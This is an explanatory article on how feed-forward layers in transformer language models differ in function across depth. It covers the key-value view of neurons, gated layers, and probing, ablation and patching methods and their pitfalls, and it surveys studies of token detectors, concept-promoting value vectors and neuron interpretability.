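# How feed-forward layers differ in function across the depth of transformer language models

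## What is a feed-forward layer, and how can its function be tested?

A transformer, the neural network design behind current large language models, alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from one word to another, while feed-forward layers transform the vector for each word separately. Papers also call feed-forward layers MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) or FFNs. In the standard design, they hold about two thirds of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

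A large model stacks dozens of feed-forward layers, all with the same form. Researchers have asked whether those near the input, in the middle and near the output differ in function, and whether content such as a fact, or a tendency to produce insults, is concentrated in particular layers or spread over many. The answers depend a good deal on what the experimenter measured, and two papers that report on "layer 10" may have measured different things.

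### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first looks up each input token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from several hundred to many thousands. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer. Many papers confusingly call the whole block a "layer". A block's depth is its position in the stack. Some papers count blocks from 0 and others from 1. Depth as a fraction of the total, such as halfway up, is often more useful for comparing models of different sizes, such as one with 12 blocks and one with 48.

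An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, uses them to gather information from those tokens' vectors, and adds the result to the current token's vector (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "in", and only attention can bring information about "Colosseum" to that position. The feed-forward layer that follows processes each position using only that position's vector.

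Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector and never replace it. Within one block:

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

x_out = x_mid + FF(x_mid)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last block, the model multiplies it by an output embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token, to get a score for each token. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues use this additive structure to write the score of a token such as "Rome" as a sum of contributions from the original embedding, each attention head and each feed-forward layer. The sum includes only direct contributions, not the effect a layer has by changing the input of every later layer. Models also rescale the vector before each layer, so the decomposition has to treat the scaling factors as fixed.

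### The feed-forward layer as a sum of value vectors

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer, leaving out constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, K and V are matrices with one row per neuron, and f is a simple non-linear function. The classic choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Taken row by row, the same formula becomes

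FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines which inputs activate it, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation mᵢ. If the residual stream has d dimensions, a layer usually has about 4d neurons. K and V then hold 8d² parameters together, compared with 4d² in the attention layer, so the feed-forward layer has about two thirds of the block's parameters. The 16-block model in Geva and colleagues' experiments had d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per feed-forward layer, or 65,536 in all.

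The names "key" and "value" come from an analogy with a lookup memory, because the input matches some keys and the layer returns the corresponding values. Older "neural memory" networks use almost the same formula but normalise the activations to sum to one. Rewriting the layer in terms of keys and values is only algebra, and it would also hold for a layer with random weights. Experiments are needed to test whether trained keys match recognisable patterns in text and whether the values favour plausible next tokens. Geva and colleagues found that the answers vary with depth.

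There is some reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. Without f, one could rotate the activations and undo the rotation in V without changing the layer's behaviour, so there would be no reason to single out individual neurons. Ferrando and colleagues point out that applying a function to each neuron separately prevents this. That makes neurons more likely to carry separate meanings, though it doesn't guarantee it.

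### A worked example

In a small example, the residual stream has two dimensions, the feed-forward layer has two neurons, and the rescaling is ignored. The input is x = (2, 1). The keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (−1, 1), the function f is a ReLU, and the first value vector is v₁ = (0, 3).

- For the first neuron, x · k₁ = 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The ReLU leaves it at 2.
- For the second neuron, x · k₂ = 2×(−1) + 1×1 = −1. The ReLU turns it into 0.

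Only the first neuron fires, so the layer's output is 2 × (0, 3) = (0, 6), regardless of the second value vector. The residual stream becomes (2, 1) + (0, 6) = (2, 7).

Suppose that the vocabulary has just two tokens, "tea" with output embedding (1, 0) and "milk" with (0, 1), and that this is the last layer. Before the layer, the scores are 2 for "tea" and 1 for "milk", so "tea" has a probability of about 73%. After it, the scores are 2 and 7, and "milk" has a probability of over 99%. The value vector on its own gives scores of 0 for "tea" and 3 for "milk", so this neuron promotes "milk". Setting the neuron's activation to zero leaves the stream at (2, 1), and the prediction goes back to "tea".

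### The gated form in current models

Most recent models use a somewhat different layer. Its commonest version, SwiGLU, has three matrices where the older one has two. In the notation of *Prox* (2026):

FF(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU (also called Swish) resembles a ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Each neuron in a gated layer has two vectors on its input side, a gate vector and an input vector, and its activation is the product SiLU(x · gate) × (x · input). Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) note in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the layer's output is still a sum of value vectors weighted by activations. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use gated layers.

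A ReLU activation can't be negative, but a gated one can be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that the same neuron can therefore add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another. Suppose the layer in the toy example has a single neuron with gate vector (1, 0), input vector (−1, 1) and value vector (0, 3). For x = (2, 1), the gate gives SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76 and the input side gives −1, so the activation is about −1.76. The layer then adds about (0, −5.3), and "milk" is no longer the top-scoring token. Gerstner and Schütze also observe that flipping the signs of a neuron's input and value vectors together leaves its behaviour unchanged. So whether a gated neuron promotes or suppresses the tokens its value vector favours depends on the sign of its activation.

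### Four ways to test a component

The arithmetic with "tea" and "milk" was a vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the output embedding matrix to find which tokens score highest. The vector can be a neuron's value vector, the output of a whole feed-forward layer or the residual stream itself. The result shows what the vector would do if it went straight to the output. A vector from an early layer also affects the output indirectly, because all the later layers take it as input. Geva and colleagues write that the method "naïvely" assumes one embedding space for all layers, and they suspect that this assumption fails in the lower ones. An early neuron may therefore have a definite function even if its top tokens look like noise.

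A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to extract a property from a model's internal activations. The experimenter collects the vectors at one point in the model for many inputs, labels each with the property, such as the word's part of speech, then trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the property is available at that point in a form the classifier can use, but the classifier may have learned the task itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a control for this that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The experimenter trains the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracts that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Non-linear probes often do well on both, so their high scores are weak evidence about the model. Belinkov also cites studies in which probes extracted a good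 deal of information from networks with randomised weights, which is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure reported without a comparison.

Ablation means removing a component's output and measuring the effect on the model. A transformer has no neutral "off" setting for a component, so the experimenter must replace the output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with its output on a different input. Ablation can show that the model's output depends on the component, but only for the inputs and replacement tested.

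The choice of replacement value can change the result. Suppose that the first neuron in the worked example has an average activation of 1.5. Mean ablation then adds 1.5 × (0, 3) = (0, 4.5), the stream becomes (2, 5.5), and the answer is still "milk" by a wide margin, whereas zero ablation changed it to "tea". Together, these results show that the answer depends on the neuron's contribution, but hardly on its response to this particular input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that, for attention heads, zero ablation removes both the average output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

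The distinction is small in many models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units that respond to grammatical agreement. The damage caused by the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five models, including Llama and Mistral. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, one of the most studied models in this field, where average activations are often well away from zero.

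The choice of replacement also strongly affects the result when an experimenter keeps a small set of components and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled outputs. The higher figure for zeros is misleading, because zeroing also removes the components that were pushing against the right answer. No replacement is entirely reliable. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any intervention puts the model in an internal state that never occurred in training. Later components can also partly compensate for a missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

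Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) teaches a version in which the experimenter first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its Eiffel Tower counterpart. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Because the prompts share everything else (English, a question of location, a landmark as subject), patching leaves the model's processing of those features intact, which ablation can't do.

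What an activation patching experiment tests depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Suppose that component C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone then doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring either is enough, but corrupting only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who corrupts them one at a time and runs no other test will miss both.

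A more serious problem for questions about depth is that a patched output also depends on earlier layers. The clean output of the feed-forward layer in block 8, for example, was computed from clean activations in all the blocks before it. Restoring that output can therefore fully recover the model's answer even if an earlier layer computed the important information and block 8 only passed it on.

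Patching one component at a time also generally can't show whether its effect depends on other components. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that a component that moves a score by 0.5 might not do so after an earlier component has changed. They tested for this in two linked groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small, and the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The assumption that an effect stays the same when other components change can therefore hold quite well, but it needs checking case by case, and a result about attention heads may not carry over to feed-forward layers.

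### Readable does not mean used

A probe is a separate classifier trained after the model, so it may detect information that the model does not use. No control on the classifier can fix this weakness.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an older transformer that fills in words in a sentence, uses the properties that probes can extract from it. They studied its final representations, which are in the residual stream, rather than any feed-forward layer. A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then erased this property by training a linear classifier to detect it, deleting the directions the classifier relied on, and repeating until no new classifier did better than guessing. BERT still predicted words with 94% accuracy. A probe could extract fine-grained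 parts of speech with 90% accuracy, and erasing them cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from erasure.

The null result for phrase starts applies only to the end of the network, and the authors suggest that BERT may use the property in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the property lowered the score by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.25 for erasing random directions, so it wasn't quite useless at the end of the network either.

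Many experimenters use a quicker version of this test, deleting only the single direction that the probe found. If performance doesn't drop, they conclude that the model doesn't use the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this inference fails because deleting that direction doesn't remove the property. Jiang trained small sequence models, including transformers, on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones, and measured the residual stream after whole blocks. After one direction was deleted, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

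Jiang illustrates the problem with two coordinates. Suppose a model writes a yes-or-no property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe relies on the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still recover y perfectly from the second. Performance collapses if the later layers used the first copy and stays the same if they used the second. Neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the model needs y, because y is still present after the deletion.

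Erasing the full set of directions showed that the models needed most of the information the probes could read. Deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9% on the odd-or-even task and a second task about composing permutations. Erasing the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, where erasing random sets of the same size removed less than 4%.

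*Refit the Probe* supports the point that a property readable at some depth need not be used there, though on narrower evidence than its title might suggest. In one training run, erasure brought a fresh probe down to 51.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%, without reducing the model's performance. That model was a Mamba, a recurrent design without attention, and no other run in the grid gave this result. More direct evidence about depth comes from Pythia-160M, a 12-block transformer that Jiang fine-tuned to count open brackets. Probe accuracy peaked at 98.8% in the last block, block 11 (counting from 0), but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage in block 7, about 30 points. The two peaks were several blocks apart in every pretrained model Jiang tested this way. Jiang argues that the damage curve measures how fragile a representation is, not whether the model needs it. Even so, a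 late peak in probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the property late.

Experiments on larger models give similar results. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements using the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B. They split the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation as a sum of a few features out of thousands. Only about 12% of the features with the most weight in the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating the features in both groups flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only in the probe and 1% for random features.

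Conversely, in vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found vectors at middle depth that influenced the answer even though probes could barely extract the count from them. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a layer has no role.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

A claim such as "layer 8 knows that the Colosseum is in Rome" can mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence.

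- The layer's input encodes the property. A probe on the vector that enters the feed-forward layer tests this.
- The layer computes the property. Something that a simple probe could not extract from the input becomes available in the output. Say the input holds two bits, a and b. No linear probe can tell from (a, b) whether they differ, but two ReLU neurons with keys (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and the same value vector produce exactly that, since their activations add up to 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.
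- The layer's weights store the property. The association between "Colosseum" and "Rome" comes from the layer's parameters and not from the prompt. The neurons that compare a and b compute something without storing any fact about the world.
- The output depends on the layer. Ablation and patching test this, within the limits above.

Any of these can hold without the others. Once attention has carried "Rome" to the last position, every later feed-forward layer receives an input that encodes the fact, whether or not its own weights have anything to do with landmarks. BERT encodes where phrases start, but its predictions hardly depend on that information. Probably the most common mistake is to conclude that a layer stores information because the model depends on that layer. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the components of GPT-2 small by their effect on a factual-recall task when replaced.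 The first feed-forward layer ranked highest whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value from another prompt, although the size of the effect varied with the method. This tested a feed-forward layer alone and is good evidence that recall depends on it. It doesn't show that the layer stores the facts, because a layer that prepares every token for later processing would rank just as high.

The storage claim is the hardest of the four to test, because observing activations isn't enough to settle it. A better test is to change the weights and see whether the association changes with little else disturbed. Even if it does, the interpretation is open to argument.

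A behaviour is localised if it depends mainly on a few identifiable layers or neurons, and distributed if it depends on small contributions from many. There is no sharp boundary between the two, and the classification can change depending on whether we count layers or neurons, because a behaviour can depend on one feed-forward layer but involve thousands of its neurons. Redundancy can also hide localisation, because if either of two layers can produce a behaviour alone, ablating them one at a time leaves the behaviour intact and it appears to depend on neither.

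### A result about a block is not yet a result about its feed-forward layer

The residual stream after a block is the sum of the block's input, the attention layer's output and the feed-forward layer's output. In the worked example, the stream went from (2, 1) to (2, 7). A probe on (2, 7) that relies on the first coordinate will succeed, and a researcher may report that the property is present "at this layer", even though the feed-forward layer did not change that coordinate.

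An effect found by patching a whole block can come from its attention layer rather than its feed-forward layer. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-block transformers to match closing brackets with opening ones, then patched clean activations into corrupted runs at successive points inside each block. Restoring the residual stream just after the feed-forward layer of block 0 recovered none of the correct answers, while restoring it just after the attention layer of block 1 recovered all of them. If the experiment had patched only whole blocks, the recovery would have been attributed to "layer 1", and a reader interested in feed-forward layers could easily have assumed that the feed-forward layer was responsible.

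(The same experiments found that nesting depth was readable from the stream and that deleting the probe's directions cost almost nothing. Jiang's argument applies to that result: unless a refitted probe fails after the deletion, a zero drop can't show that the model ignores depth. Sharma and colleagues themselves report other interventions suggesting that attention does make use of those directions.)

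Researchers can also make smaller mistakes when reading saved hidden states. Jiang notes that for the Pythia family, a standard option for saving them returns the residual stream before each block, followed by a final entry taken after the last rescaling. Anyone who treats entry 8 as the output of block 8 is therefore off by one block, and anyone who probes the last entry but intervenes on the last block's raw output is comparing two different vectors.

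An experimenter can study a feed-forward layer separately from the rest of the model by replacing its output while leaving the attention layer in place, comparing the residual stream just before and just after it, or examining its key and value vectors. Replacing a whole block doesn't isolate the feed-forward layer because it also removes attention, and neither does patching the residual stream at some depth, because that transfers everything the earlier layers have added.

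## What do feed-forward neurons detect and promote at different depths?

A common claim is that lower feed-forward layers detect surface patterns in text, such as a particular last word, while upper layers detect topics and meanings. This claim comes from the key-value paper by Geva and colleagues, who studied first the keys and then the values of a 16-block model trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia.

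### What activates a neuron

Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. They ran the model on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and recorded each neuron's activation at the prefix's last token. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest activation and looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of them. The student labelled a pattern "shallow" if it was a recurring word or phrase and "semantic" if it was a recurring topic.

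The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Counting layers from 1, shallow patterns dominated in layers 1–9 and semantic ones in layers 10–16. One neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes", whatever the subject, while one in layer 16 fired on passages about television shows that had no obvious wording in common. Many neurons fell between these extremes. For a neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 stretches of text ended in "press", but some of these were about pressing a button and others about journalists. One of the remaining four ended in "news", so the neuron seems to have been somewhat sensitive to topic too.

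In a second test, which did not rely on human judgement, the researchers took 100 neurons per layer and the 50 stretches of text that activated each one most. They deleted the first, the last or a random token and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation most, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. This fits the idea that upper neurons depend less on the exact last token.

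Both experiments measured feed-forward neurons directly, but a neuron's activation also depends on the residual stream that enters its layer. Near the input, that stream is still close to the embedding of the current token, because few attention layers have added context. A neuron in layer 1 could therefore hardly detect a television theme spread over a whole sentence, whatever key it had learned. The experiments show that feed-forward layers at different depths respond to different things, but attention, rather than the feed-forward layers, could be largely responsible for the shift from wording to meaning.

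### From the trigger to the next word

If a neuron is a small memory, its value vector should promote words that tend to follow the pattern its key detects. To test this, Geva and colleagues projected every value vector onto the vocabulary and compared its top word with the word that came next in the neuron's most activating example. The two almost never matched in layers 1–10, but from layer 11 on the match rate rose quickly, to 3.5%.

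In a layer of 4,096 neurons, that is about 140 neurons. The authors compare this rate with 0.0004%, the rate for picking a word at random from the model's vocabulary of about 268,000. This comparison is lenient because some words are much more common than others, so a value vector that favoured "the" would match quite often whatever its key detected. A stricter control would have paired each key with the value vector of a different neuron in the same layer. On the other hand, a neuron that promotes a dozen plausible continuations can easily fail to match one example exactly. The actual next word also tended to rank higher in the value vector's list in the upper layers, a result that doesn't depend on exact matches.

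In one of the clearest cases, a neuron in layer 15 had "each" as its top word, and "each" was the next word in 68% of the 50 stretches of text that activated it most. Of the 100 value vectors with the most confident top word, 97 were in layers 11–16. For 46 of the 100, that word came next in at least one of the 50 top examples.

A single neuron rarely determines a layer's output, though. On 4,000 new stretches of text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once. In every layer, the top word of the layer's summed output was not the top word of any of its 4,096 neurons in at least about 68% of cases. When a neuron's top word did match, it was often a very common word such as "of", or the text was under five tokens long. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may hold a few very frequent patterns, while most predictions need many neurons together.

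The same thing happens when the layer's output is added to the residual stream. Usually the stream's top word doesn't change. When it does, the new top word is rarely the one the feed-forward layer scores highest. Suppose the stream gives "tea" a score of 5, "juice" 4 and "milk" 0, and the layer adds −3, 1 and 2. The layer scores "milk" highest, but the totals are 2, 5 and 2, so "juice" becomes the top word. The authors conjecture that the layer may veto the leading candidate. They also found that the stream's top word already matched the model's final answer in about a third of cases in the lowest few layers, and much more often from layer 10 up. This measurement covers the residual stream, so it includes attention's contributions too.

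### How much weight the 2020 evidence can bear

Ten neurons are about 0.24% of a layer, and one unusual neuron among ten can shift a layer's result by several points. The boundary between layers 9 and 10 is therefore much less certain than the general trend. Only one student read each neuron's examples, so we don't know how often two readers would agree, and the "press" neuron shows that the distinction between shallow and semantic isn't always obvious. The token-deletion test, which used ten times as many neurons and no annotators, supports the trend but doesn't identify a boundary.

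A bigger worry is that the students saw only the 25 strongest examples out of a huge number. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what this can hide. A neuron near the input of a 70-million-parameter model fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But across 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who read only those 20 examples would think the neuron specializes in German.

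Geva and colleagues also didn't repeat the exercise with random directions in place of keys. Near the input, the stream mostly encodes the current token, so the top examples for a random direction would probably share their last word too. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weaker evidence of a trained detector in the lower layers than in the upper ones.

The near-zero match rate in layers 1–10 is also ambiguous. Neurons in these layers may not promote next words at all, or, as the authors suspected, they may use a different coordinate system, which would make projecting their outputs onto the vocabulary misleading.

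### Value vectors that favour a concept

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used a looser test. Graduate students read each value vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens and looked for anything that at least four of them had in common, whereas the earlier test required the vector to predict the next word. One GPT-2 vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers", and another's included "which", "whose" and "whom".

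The researchers again sampled ten vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-block GPT-2. This time they included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones as a control.

| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Range across layers (value vectors) | 40–70% | 20–65% |

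Real vectors were considerably more readable than random ones. In the Wikipedia model, the students found only names in the random vectors, and no semantic or syntactic concepts. They found readable concepts in real vectors at every depth. Many value vectors in the lower layers, which looked like noise in 2020, do favour a coherent group of words, though not the particular word that comes next. The result is less secure for GPT-2, where the least readable layer, at about 20%, was barely above the average for random vectors.

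The combined output of a layer's neurons was harder to interpret than the individual neurons. When the students examined the output of whole feed-forward layers, excluding common function words and punctuation, only 19.7% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2 fitted a concept.

Geva and colleagues then asked whether these layers promote a word by raising its score or by lowering the scores of its rivals. In a 24-block GPT-2, they took the ten neurons in each layer that added most to the residual stream and measured how much each raised or lowered a word's score. When a layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place, the highest score these neurons gave that word averaged 8.5 and the lowest averaged −4.9. When a layer knocked the leading word out of first place, the highest and lowest scores for that word averaged 4.0 and −3.6, and the average over all ten neurons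 was close to zero. So the leading word mostly lost its place because other words overtook it, which counts against the veto conjecture of 2020. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading word's score.

These measurements all use vocabulary projection, so they describe direct effects on the output. Some causal support comes from an experiment in which turning up ten value vectors that favoured harmless words cut toxic completions by 47%.

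### Token detectors and dead neurons

Reading neurons by hand doesn't scale, and later surveys used statistics instead of annotators. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) recorded only whether each neuron was active in OPT models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, so an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the layer's output.

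The two halves of these models looked quite different. In a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the first half of the largest model were "dead", meaning they never fired. The second half had almost no dead neurons. Some dead neurons may respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Voita and colleagues suggest that there are few enough surface patterns for some to have their own neurons in a large model, with other neurons left unused, while the finer concepts of the upper layers far outnumber the neurons and have to share them.

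They then searched the first half for token detectors. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was present, and a handful of tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 of them, each typically responding to variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". This supports the claim about surface patterns with far more neurons than the 160 read by hand. But the model has over two million feed-forward neurons, so these detectors make up only about 0.2% of the total.

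Successive layers mostly had detectors for different tokens. In the largest model, no layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000. In this respect, the lower layers seem to share the task of detecting tokens rather than each performing a separate step.

The value vector of a detector for "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", as the key-value account would predict, but it also lowered the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of token detectors had value vectors that lowered the scores of their own trigger tokens. Earlier work missed this because it looked only at the tokens each value vector promoted most. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the identity of the current word as it builds a prediction of the next. They inferred this from the weights and did not switch the neurons off to test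 whether the word's identity then persisted.

Some neurons responded to a token's position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons each fired only at certain positions, and together they covered every position in the input. Such neurons don't fit an account in which every key matches a textual pattern. The finding may not generalize, because these neurons were less clear-cut in the larger models and because OPT adds a position vector to each token's embedding, which many newer models don't do.

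### Phrases near the input, contexts in the middle

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes (classifiers) on the feed-forward activations of seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use at most k neurons, with k as low as 1. The researchers used these probes to test for over 100 chosen properties.

Researchers searched the early layers for neurons that detect two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their individual words, such as "social security". Many neurons separated the target phrase almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a great variety of unrelated phrases. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons.

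Several neurons can together identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. Suppose that three neurons each fire on dozens of phrases, but only "social security" activates all three. A later layer can then identify that phrase from the sum of their activations. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activation worked almost exactly like this. This scheme, called superposition, suits phrases because only one can end at a given token, so they seldom interfere with one another. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers uses superposition much more than the rest, but they base this on the sizes of weights and biases, interpreted with the help of toy models.

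Some neurons in the middle layers responded to the type of text. One fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go, and others fired on French. To test these neurons, the researchers held single neurons at zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%, which suggests that larger models rely less on any one neuron. Because the ablation changed only feed-forward neurons, it is better evidence of their function than a list of examples.

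Voita and colleagues found dedicated neurons in the lower layers, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found mixed ones. This is probably partly because the first study looked at single tokens and the second at phrases. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but there are vastly more possible phrases, so a model has enough neurons to dedicate some to individual tokens but not to most phrases. Model size may also matter, because token detectors were most numerous in OPT models much larger than any Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Both results are consistent with the idea that lower layers deal with wording, but they differ on whether one neuron is enough to represent a pattern there.

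### A single question traced through a newer model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows neurons at different depths contributing to the same answer in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks and gated feed-forward layers. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer, selected 257 neurons on that basis, and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions.

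| What the neurons respond to or promote | Blocks, counted from 0 |
|---|---|
| Dallas and other places in Texas | 0, 5 |
| The idea of a state | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| The idea of a capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 6, 21 |
| Answering with a capital city | 17, 21, 23 |
| Answering "Austin" | 30, 31 |

The order roughly matches the older work's pattern, with words from the question near the bottom and words of the answer near the top. But the stages are not cleanly divided, because the idea of a capital appears from block 3 to block 20 and "Texas" has neurons in both halves. Changing the strength of each group of neurons changed the model's top answer, except for the "state" group. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron in block 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital.

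Some of these neurons were specific to a language. The lowest "state" neuron, in block 0, responds to the English word, while one in block 2 responds to the word in several languages. For "capital", the English neuron is in block 3 and the multilingual one is in block 4. This hints that the lower layers turn the words of one language into something more general. The French neurons in Pythia, which mark the language of a whole passage, are mostly in the middle layers, but both patterns could occur in the same model. The Llama evidence is weak because it comes from one question, automatically written descriptions and selection by hand.

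### Is a single neuron the right unit?

All these surveys assume that it makes sense to ask what a single neuron does, but for several years the prevailing view was that it mostly doesn't. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because so many respond to inputs unrelated to each other. Many researchers studied the features that sparse autoencoders extract instead.

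Arora and colleagues challenged that view in 2026 by comparing neurons with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They kept a small set of neurons and replaced the rest with their average activations. About 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and autoencoder features did no better. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the feed-forward layer's summed output, where the contributions of individual neurons can't be separated. Circuits built from that output had to be about 100 times larger.

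*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the much broader claim that most neurons have one main job. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons did, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had explained about 1.7% of the neurons it studied. Cammarata argues that when a neuron seems to mix unrelated jobs, its original job has usually grown in small, sensible steps. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

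Cammarata says that the 90% figure varies with depth, with how many weak activations one counts, and with what one counts as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages, which could count as one thing or two.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its feed-forward layers into many groups of neurons and runs only a few groups for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter this little, the difficulty of interpreting them is less of a problem, and the old practice of reading only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly looks more defensible.

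The result carries over only partly to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Models without separate experts had to keep far more than 8% of their neurons, including 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 and 21.5% in the largest. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A neuron can therefore be readable by itself and still be one of many that a prediction depends on.

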